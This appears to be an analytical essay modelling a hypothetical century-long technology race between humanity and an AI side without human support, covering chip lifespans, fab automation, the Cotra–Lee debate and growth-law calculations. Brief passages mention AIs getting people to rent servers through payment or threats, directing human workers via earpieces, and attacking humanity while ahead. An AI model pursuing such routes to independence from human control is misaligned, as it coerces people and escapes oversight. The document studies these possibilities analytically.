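According to a widely repeated claim, AI chips last at most three years under heavy use. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the claim to an anonymous investor's tweet quoting an unnamed Google architect, who was probably paid for the interview. Goedecke also cites some evidence that chips can last longer. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old chips of its own design at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020.

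Some of the short estimates of chip lifespan are based on how long a chip stays profitable. Fortune (2026) reports an investor's calculation that an Nvidia H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth. Companies replace such chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. The AI side of the race couldn't buy newer ones, so it would run each chip until it broke.

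The best long record of chip failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 graphics chips from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes from it an average life of 2.8 years and a failure rate of about 0.3 a year. At that rate, only about 40% of the chips would last three years. Goedecke finds that over 95% of the chips in the coolest part of each cabinet lasted three years, and that most were still working after six. Cooling explains some of the gap, and so does a group of chips that failed unusually early, since the replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer.

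*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller, more recent test, in which a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 chips ran for a year and had 58 breakdowns. In 50 of them, restarting a program or a machine was usually enough, and software could do that alone. The other eight needed a repairer to replace parts: one graphics chip, five ordinary processors and two network cards.

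Only one graphics chip in 128 failed, but a processor failure can also idle the eight graphics chips that its server's processors control. If the five processors had failed in five different servers and nobody had replaced them, 40 of the 128 graphics chips would have been idle by the end of the year. If the same share of the remaining chips dropped out every year, about 2% would still be running after ten years. This is a pessimistic reading of one year with used parts, and a cluster designed to run unattended would have more spares, but Version A uses data centres as they stand.

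Other figures suggest the hardware would last decades at best. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM found that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2–5% a month, and only the manufacturer could fix many of the failures. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the illustrative figure of one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, or about six years. If chips failed at that steady rate and never wore out, 17% would be left after ten years, and the last chip in a cluster of 100,000 would fail after roughly 70 years. Better software could make up for the lost chips for a long time, but it would still need some that work.

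Power or cooling would probably fail before the chips, though. A gas-fired power station needs a constant supply of gas, a nuclear reactor has to stop for refuelling every year or two, and backup generators usually hold enough fuel for a few days. Cooling systems have pumps and fans that wear out. Solar panels need no fuel, but running a data centre on them all night takes batteries, which also wear out. Without people to supply fuel and make repairs, most data centres would shut down within days or months, before their AI had time for much research.

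In the real world, an AI might find a way round this. Cold Takes suggests that AIs could get people to rent property and servers for them through persuasion, payment or threats, or could control robots remotely. The rules of the race forbid this because the two sides may not trade or communicate.

### Who keeps a chip factory running

To last a century, the AI side would need new chips, and making them still takes people. Chip factories are among the most automated workplaces. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most cutting-edge chips, each plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines, and AI helps run them because people could not keep track of so many. According to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*, only the equipment engineers had to be on site during the pandemic. The company still employs more than 80,000 people. TSMC tells applicants for technician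 jobs that they will monitor the automated systems, respond to alarms and work with engineers to restore stability.

A labour dispute at Samsung in April 2026 gave some idea of what happens when those people stay away. According to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (2026), the union said that output of made-to-order chips fell 58% and output of memory chips fell 18% during one eight-hour night shift, when many workers had gone to a rally instead of coming in. Samsung declined to comment, and the union had an interest in reporting a large drop. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* attributes the smaller drop at the memory plants to their greater automation.

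A longer stoppage does more damage to a fab. Samsung began cutting production six days before an 18-day strike its union had planned for May. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike* thought the lines would need two to three weeks after the strike to restart and stabilise. A last-minute pay deal averted the strike.

The hardest work to automate is maintenance, which means regularly inspecting, cleaning and replacing parts before a machine fails. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*, citing an industry white paper, reports that fabs still rely heavily on workers' experience and manual work for this. In a summer 2025 survey it describes, 79 people at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix expected automating maintenance to take 8.23 years on average, and about half said ten. They blamed a lack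 of standards more than a lack of technology. Machines differ so much in layout, data formats and procedures that a robot programmed for one can't service another.

Samsung, TSMC, SK Hynix and Intel have set faster targets, all aiming for fabs that run themselves by about 2030. Samsung says that on the packaging lines it has already converted, production staff fell by about 85% and equipment breakdowns by nearly 90%. But packaging, which comes after the chips are made, is simpler than etching them. Samsung did not set up a permanent robotics team for its etching plants until September 2026. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*, the team is still working out where robots should travel and how to store parts for them. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports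 that modern fabs still need people to unpack products and move materials between floors, while workers in older ones push wafers around on carts.

An unmanned fab would still depend on thousands of suppliers. In June 2026, ready-mixed concrete drivers in South Korea went on strike, and work on new Samsung and SK Hynix fabs reportedly stalled (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). A self-sufficient AI would need to make and deliver its own concrete, along with everything else needed to build a fab.

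Power generation is harder to assess. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI, including power production, and record which jobs people do and which robots do. Without that map, nobody can say with much confidence how many people a data centre depends on.

### Cotra and Lee on when robots could take over

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Her opponent, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

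Lee draws on years of writing about robots. Six years earlier he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He learned something similar from Waymo's self-driving cars. Ten years ago their software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

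Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough AI. She says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are not very useful today but could become so with better AI. She compares them to self-driving cars, where the software was the harder part. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training, and she expects training robots on a wide range of physical tasks, which developers have begun to do, to work in much the same way. She points to Google DeepMind's videos from the previous year, in which robots coped with small changes in their surroundings.

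Lee thinks robots' bodies also fall short, starting with the hands. Dancing is easy for robots because it is mostly physics, but picking up something fragile takes just the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that today's sensors can't record the touch signals robots would need to learn from. She also gives the usual reply, that robots could combine other sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

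People who work in fabs have met the same problem. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, written soon after the first maintenance robots reached production lines, Samsung engineer Joel Warner says that fitting a rubber seal or driving a screw is still a significant challenge for a robot. A human hand can move in 23 independent ways, more than most robotic hands can. Lee doesn't think robots need perfect hands, however. If cheap and reliable robots had clumsy hands, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

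He worries more about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If each robot broke down once a week, a workforce of ten million would need 520 million repairs a year. Robots could do the repairs, but if each repair took one robot two days, repairs would take up almost 30% of the workforce's time. If each took a week, the robots would have no time for anything else. Building new robots and mining the metal for them would also take up robots' time. A population of robots can sustain itself only if each robot does more work in its lifetime than it takes to make and maintain one.

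Cotra asks whether, once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough, it would make sense to extrapolate from a steady annual doubling of production, as people do for solar panels. Lee agrees that production would then be fairly predictable, and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Cotra's annual doubling gives a similar timeline. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, the total would pass 100 million in a little over 13 years and a billion in under 17, if none wore out. They disagree more about whether today's robots count as the start of the trend than about how fast robots would multiply.

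### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning, and much of this isn't in the textbooks.

TSMC has had trouble moving such knowledge even with its own staff. Its founder, Morris Chang, recalled cost, people and cultural problems at its first American fab, in a speech that the newsletter SemiAnalysis quotes. He also said the company was far better prepared for its second attempt, in Arizona, so the difficulty shrinks with practice.

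Cotra replies first that AI companies could train models on the unwritten skills themselves, because automating them would be profitable. Her second reply is that a sufficiently general AI could learn as a newcomer does, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first, and improving by trial and error. Lee doubts the first reply because he suspects that fabs have already automated most of the routine work and are short of experts whose knowledge is hard to transfer. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is outpacing TSMC's capacity, so companies will spend heavily to find out whether the skills can be automated.

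The debate over unwritten knowledge matters most for the AI side of the race, because the AI could not have brought that knowledge with it on disk. Trial and error in a chip factory is also slow and expensive, since it uses real machines and wafers. Thousands of copies of a model could study the results, but they would have to wait for the same wafers.

### Routes without humanoid robots

A fixed robot arm is usually cheaper and more durable than a humanoid one, and can do most of a given factory job if somebody brings it the parts. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. This would make people very productive but leave AI dependent on them. Cotra thinks specialised machines could still take over a large part of the chain, but concedes that the last few jobs might need humanoids or something more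 exotic.

Her more exotic possibility is that very capable AI might skip today's machines altogether. It could direct people and robots in laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological devices that replicate themselves, and perhaps end up running on something like bacteria, which copy themselves within hours from common elements. Lee doesn't rule this out, and thinks smart enough AI would probably figure something out. But he compares it to building a real bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but no engineer can make a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Such a new approach could take decades to develop.

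A less exotic option for the AI side is to make older chips, which could still run it, but slowly. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of Nvidia V100s, which went on sale in 2018. TSMC makes them with a much older process than it uses for today's best chips. Together, 128 of them could run a language model with 70 billion weights, which is too big for any one of them. They were about 25 times slower than eight of Nvidia's much newer B200s and used far more energy per word.

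### People who follow instructions

Both debaters expect an easier milestone to come first, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI with all the technical knowledge tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might then need only thousands of human helpers. Lee disagrees, because the awkward jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile, and someone else has to climb the telephone poles and crawl under the buildings. He thinks the robots would probably need tens of millions of helpers, though he isn't sure.

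Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and she would like to track how that number falls. Version B of the race is therefore more generous to the AI side than it sounds. Its caretakers are a workforce the size of a large country's, including miners, drivers and builders, rather than a few technicians. They bring their unwritten skills and know how to make today's chips, so the AI side starts with a working chip supply.

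The difficulty would begin when the AI tried to make a better chip. It would have to invent the new process and explain it to workers through their earpieces, and the people who would normally notice problems might report only what it had asked them to measure. Nothing in Cotra and Lee's debate rules out the AI succeeding, but its instructions would have to be good enough to replace the judgement of experienced engineers.

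### Robots from the start

In Version C, the AI side has the robots that Lee thinks are decades away. They have capable hands, last long enough to be worth building, and can make more robots. These robots would answer most of his objections, but not the one about knowledge. If they arrived without the skills of TSMC's engineers, the AI side would have to relearn those skills while its existing chips wore out. At Epoch's illustrative failure rate, half the chips would have failed in four years and about 97% in twenty, although robots could slow the loss by repairing servers and salvaging parts. If relearning took as long as Lee fears, the AI would be doing the hardest part of the work with the least computing power. A cautious AI would probably start with the simplest chips it could make.

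If today's AI needs tens of millions of people, version C has to start with a comparable number of robots, or the AI side has to shrink until its robots can support it.

Lee's median forecast of 50 years and Cotra's ten-year forecast both put self-sufficient AI within the hundred years of a race that began today. But they are forecasting a world in which people keep designing robots, building factories and training better models. Cotra says her forecast depends on companies automating software and physical work at the same time, which they are now trying to do. In version A, all of this work stops on the first day, when robots still can't reliably fit a rubber seal and no one is left to improve them.

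## Who wins the race under different assumptions

If caretakers or robots keep the AI side's hardware running, the winner depends on how fast each side's technology advances over a century. Decades of economic research suggest that humanity would find technological progress harder in the next hundred years than in the last.

### The human baseline

American income per person has long grown about 2% a year, a pace that multiplies it about sevenfold in a century (1.02^100 is 7.2). But sustaining that growth has taken more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that across various industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while each researcher achieved sharply less. By then, doubling the density of computer chips on the schedule known as Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early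 1970s.

Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, writes that the worldwide number of people searching for ideas limits how fast living standards can grow in the long run. Since the 1950s, longer schooling and a rising share of investment going into ideas have also raised American growth, but neither years of schooling nor that share can rise forever. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* concludes that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years and could slow markedly. One hope for faster growth is that the world will find "new Einsteins", talented people who now never get to do research.

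Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. If it is right, a model built on their findings underestimates what humanity could do with a fixed number of researchers.

The growth law gives the level of technology humanity reaches. Let each side's technology start at level 1, and let λ be 1, so that twice the research effort produces twice the progress. For humanity, let β be 3, close to the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. Research effort then has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep technology growing at a steady rate. If effort grows by about 6% a year, technology grows by 2% a year and reaches 7.2 in year 100. If effort stays constant, technology reaches only 1.9.

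Growth of 6% a year in research effort would be hard to sustain for a century, because it multiplies the effort about 340 times. The world has roughly ten million researchers, so if the extra effort came only from hiring, humanity would need 3.4 billion of them. Research effort has grown more slowly in the past. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) puts its growth at 4.2% a year, with new ideas contributing growth of 1.61% a year. At 4% a year, humanity would need about 500 million researchers by the end of the race and would reach level 4.2.

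### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, argues that AI will probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. If technology had advanced ten times as fast from 1925 on, people would have flown nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925 and walked on the moon in mid-1929.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper and the stock of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold. While AI does little of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as all humans together, the total starts growing at roughly the AI rate.

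They then ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. They use λ = 0.75, which allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β = 2.4, which allows for ideas getting harder to find. Research effort must jump about 21-fold at once to make progress ten times as fast, then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace. After ten years it is about 600 times its original level.

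Their conservative scenario far exceeds that. It assumes that training runs have stopped getting bigger and that AI does not accelerate its own software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over a decade, it grows about ten million-fold and technology improves about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the ordinary rate.

Research also needs laboratories, and some experiments have to wait for others to finish. If thinking accounts for 70% of research effort and physical inputs for the rest, the initial jump has to be nearly four times as large, which is easily met in this scenario. Waiting for experiments is a bigger problem for the scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a case where extra researchers add less and less because only sequential experiments are left to do. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow by about 20% a year, a little over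 ten times the normal rate, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They say the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this assumption, though overall they still consider it more likely than not.

A single such decade would almost be enough to win the hundred-year race. If the AI side made a century's worth of progress in its first ten years and then stopped, humanity would catch up only at the end. If it made three centuries' worth, humanity would not catch up before the race ended.

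But MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade when AI matches all human researchers combined, and they expect people to have built that AI. The AI side of the race would have to reach that point alone, and it couldn't count on the number of chips doubling each year. Efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year, the rate in the conservative scenario, would by themselves raise its research effort about 9,500-fold in a decade, if it could sustain them without people.

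In an older survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent put the chance of explosive technological progress at 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within 30 years.

### Running the race

Nobody has measured how fast today's AI would advance technology without human ideas. Suppose that in version B, the AI side, with its caretakers, starts by advancing technology 10% a year, five times humanity's pace. This figure and the values of β are only illustrative.

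With λ = 1, and with research effort R and technology A both starting at 1, the growth law is:

growth rate of A = g × R / A^β

Here g is the growth rate at the start. Multiplying both sides by A^β shows that A^β rises at a rate of β × g × R a year, so adding up the research effort gives the level of technology:

A^β in year T = 1 + β × g × (total research effort up to year T)

Without self-improvement, the AI side keeps making discoveries but never becomes better at research. Its research effort stays constant and totals 100 after 100 years. With β = 3, technology reaches (1 + 3 × 0.1 × 100)^(1/3), or about 3.1.

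With self-improvement, suppose that research effort rises in step with technology, so that R = A. The growth rate becomes g / A^(β−1), which is the same law with β − 1 in place of β. The level in year T is then:

A = (1 + (β − 1) × g × T)^(1/(β−1))

With β = 3, the AI side reaches the square root of 21, about 4.6. With β = 1, the formula would divide by zero, but the growth rate stays at 10%. Compounded continuously for a century, that gives e^10, or about 22,000. With β = 0.8, growth speeds up. Technology reaches 32 in year 25 and 3,125 in year 40, and the formula goes to infinity in year 50. Physical limits would take over before then.

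The table sets these results against the three human scores.

| AI side | AI level in year 100 | Humanity at 7.2 (effort grows 6% a year) | Humanity at 4.2 (effort grows 4% a year) | Humanity at 1.9 (effort constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: hardware fails | 0 | Humanity wins | Humanity wins | Humanity wins |
| Version B: constant effort, β = 3 | 3.1 | Humanity wins | Humanity wins | AI wins |
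| Version B: self-improvement, β = 3 | 4.6 | Humanity wins | AI wins narrowly | AI wins |
| Version B: self-improvement, β = 2 | 11 | AI wins | AI wins | AI wins |
| Version B: self-improvement, β = 1 | About 22,000 | AI wins | AI wins | AI wins |
| Version B: self-improvement, β = 0.8 | No finite value after year 50 | AI wins | AI wins | AI wins |

When humanity wins version B, it usually comes from behind. Against the 7.2 baseline, an AI side with constant effort leads until about year 45, and one with self-improvement and β = 3 leads until about year 68. In both cases, the side leading at year 30 eventually loses.

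The AI side can also win without accelerating. With β = 2, its percentage growth slows every year, but it still finishes well ahead. Against humanity at 7.2, it wins with any β below about 2.35, which corresponds to returns to research (r) above about 0.43. It can therefore win even when r is below 1, the threshold that determines whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

An r above 1 doesn't guarantee that AI wins either, because the starting pace also matters. Suppose today's models could advance technology by only 1% a year without human ideas. With β = 0.8, their progress would accelerate throughout the century but reach only about 3.1, compared with humanity's baseline of 7.2. With β at about 1 and a starting pace of 2%, the same as humanity's, they would finish level.

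### Better software and better technology

The bottom two rows of the table take a β that is plausible for AI software and apply it to all technology. Eth and Davidson's estimates of r for software, between 1 and 4, correspond to a β of 1 or less when λ is 1. Estimates of β for whole economies are around 2.4 to 3.1. Cunningham and colleagues note that in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has always required more and more research. An AI side could therefore improve its own software explosively and still find batteries and medicines as hard to improve as people do.

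A two-step version of the model allows for this. In it, software gains quickly multiply the AI side's research effort by M, and the effort then stays at that level. If β is 3 for technology in general, the AI side finishes at (1 + 30M)^(1/3), which beats humanity's 7.2 if M is at least 13. If M is 1,000, the AI side finishes at about 31, which is still a clear win but far below 22,000.

Limited laboratory capacity could reduce the lead further. If thinking makes up 70% of research effort and physical inputs the other 30%, and the physical inputs stay fixed, the AI side needs about 38 times as much thinking to win. A 1,000-fold increase in thinking takes it to about 16. If extra thinking can't replace experiments so easily, and research effort is instead the harmonic mean of the two, effort can't double however much thinking increases. The AI side then finishes at 3.9 or less, and loses whether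 humanity finishes at 4.2 or 7.2.

So the winner can depend on which of two reasonable descriptions of a laboratory we use. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reduce the problem by thinking at enormous length about the design of each experiment, reusing old data, and running simulations in fields such as materials science. They also expect AI to direct many more people in laboratory work. The caretakers in version B could do this work only if enough of them could be spared from the mines and chip factories.

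Better AI software might also do little to improve the AI side's general research ability. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI surpasses people at improving algorithms, but a lack of suitable data limits its practical abilities elsewhere. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. In that case, M would stay close to 1 despite very large gains in software, and the AI side would finish near 3.1.

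### Chips, successors and a second AI

In version A, the AI side loses whatever its β, because its hardware would stop working long before year 100.

The result in version B depends on whether the caretakers only replace worn-out chips or also add to the stock. In the calculations above, humanity's research effort grows while the AI side's stock of chips stays fixed. If the caretakers enlarged that stock by 4% a year, the AI side would match humanity's 7.2 without any self-improvement. At 6% a year, it would reach about 12. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year, so 4% would be far slower than current growth. Even so, the stock of chips and the power stations to run them would have to expand 50-fold over the century.

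In version C, robots could do the expanding. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories could double their number every two years if all of them made more factories. Only three-quarters do, so the total doubles about every two and a half years. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would increase 100-fold in about 17 years. Supplying that much energy would require capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts. The AI side would then have no shortage of laboratories or chips, and would win almost regardless of β, provided that its robots worked and it learned to run the factories.

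The two rows with β = 3 differ in whether the AI side may train successors. If the rules froze the weights, the AI side would have to rely on notes and better scaffolds. The 3.1 would then probably be too high, because it assumes that the same models keep finding new ideas for a century. If the argument about research taste is right, they would run out. A frozen AI side could still beat a humanity whose research effort never grew, but it would have little chance against one whose effort kept growing at its historical rate.

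If people are allowed to build AI again, the human side gets most of the AI side's advantages after a delay, because both sides start with today's knowledge, including how to train a frontier model. If rebuilding takes ten years and humanity's new AI then improves as the other side's did, with β = 2 humanity reaches at least 10, against 11 for the AI side. Human scientists would have to add just over 10% to win, and they would probably add much more.

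The delay matters more when progress compounds. With β = 1, humanity's AI reaches about 8,100, so the human researchers would have to nearly triple that to catch up. With β = 0.8, the AI side reaches physical limits around year 50 and humanity about ten years later. By year 100 the two would probably be nearly tied.

### A late breakthrough

An AI side that can't improve itself in 2027 might learn to in 2070. If its chance of learning to, p, is 1% each year, it has about a 63% chance of doing so within the century, but it also has to do so early enough to win.

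If the AI side follows the slow path toward 3.1 until the breakthrough and then advances by 10% a year, it needs the breakthrough by year 91 to beat humanity at 7.2. With a 1% chance of a breakthrough each year, it has about a 60% chance of meeting that deadline. Even if it made no progress before the breakthrough, 20 years of growth afterward would be enough to win, and its chance of winning would be about 55%. The deadline therefore lowers its chance only a little. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the AI side's chance of winning on the slow path is about 9%.

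Whether p is above zero matters more, because copies of a model may share a blind spot. If p is equally likely to be 1% or zero, the AI side's overall chance of winning by this route is about 30%, half what it would be if p were known to be 1%. After 50 years without a breakthrough, the probability that p is 1% would fall from 50% to about 38%, so the AI side would be less likely to win in the second half of the race than it was in the first.

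Training more varied successors could improve these odds, but every attempt needs working hardware. In version A, the power would probably fail within months, so a 1% chance per year would come to less than 1% in total.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the time that experiments take. With β = 0.8, the AI side's technology grows by 50% a year in year 40 and by 500% a year in year 49. Slow experiments, such as a two-year corrosion test, would hold back progress long before growth got that fast. These delays would probably change the margin of victory more than the winner, because the AI side is already far ahead by then. They matter more in closer races, where they could cancel the AI side's head start.

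Setting λ to 1 also favours the AI side, since it assumes the millionth copy of a model contributes as much as the first. This might be nearly true, for a reason MacAskill and Moorhouse report. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that about half of the apparent waste from adding human researchers comes from recruiting less able people, which wouldn't happen with copies. But copies also think alike, which lowers the value of adding more of them. If λ were 0.75, a 1,000-fold increase in copies would count as only about a 180-fold increase in effort. The race model also treats every discovery as real, so it would count an AI side's research effort even if that effort had produced only false results.

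The model also assumes that neither side attacks the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss "Thucydides' Trap", in which a leading power that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to go to war while it is ahead. In the rows where humanity wins from behind, the AI side would be that leading power for decades. Humanity would have a similar reason to cut the AI side's power in year 1. Either side might also destroy itself with its inventions, and would then score nothing.

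Technology also advances unevenly, which a single number can't show. Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, imagines AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people and develops in about five years what might take humanity 500. He acknowledges that some kinds of progress can't run in parallel. The commenter titotal, replying to the essay, considers the future less predictable than Dickens does, and writes that someone in 1965 would have been confused by a world with immensely powerful pocket computers in which no one had travelled beyond the moon.

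If one side leads in software and the other in physical technology, the winner depends on how much each field counts. Suppose the AI side improves its software 1,000-fold and makes no progress in physical technology, while humanity improves both 7.2-fold. If each side's score is a weighted geometric mean and software counts for half, the AI side scores about 32 to humanity's 7.2 and wins. If software counts for a quarter, the AI side scores about 5.6 and loses.
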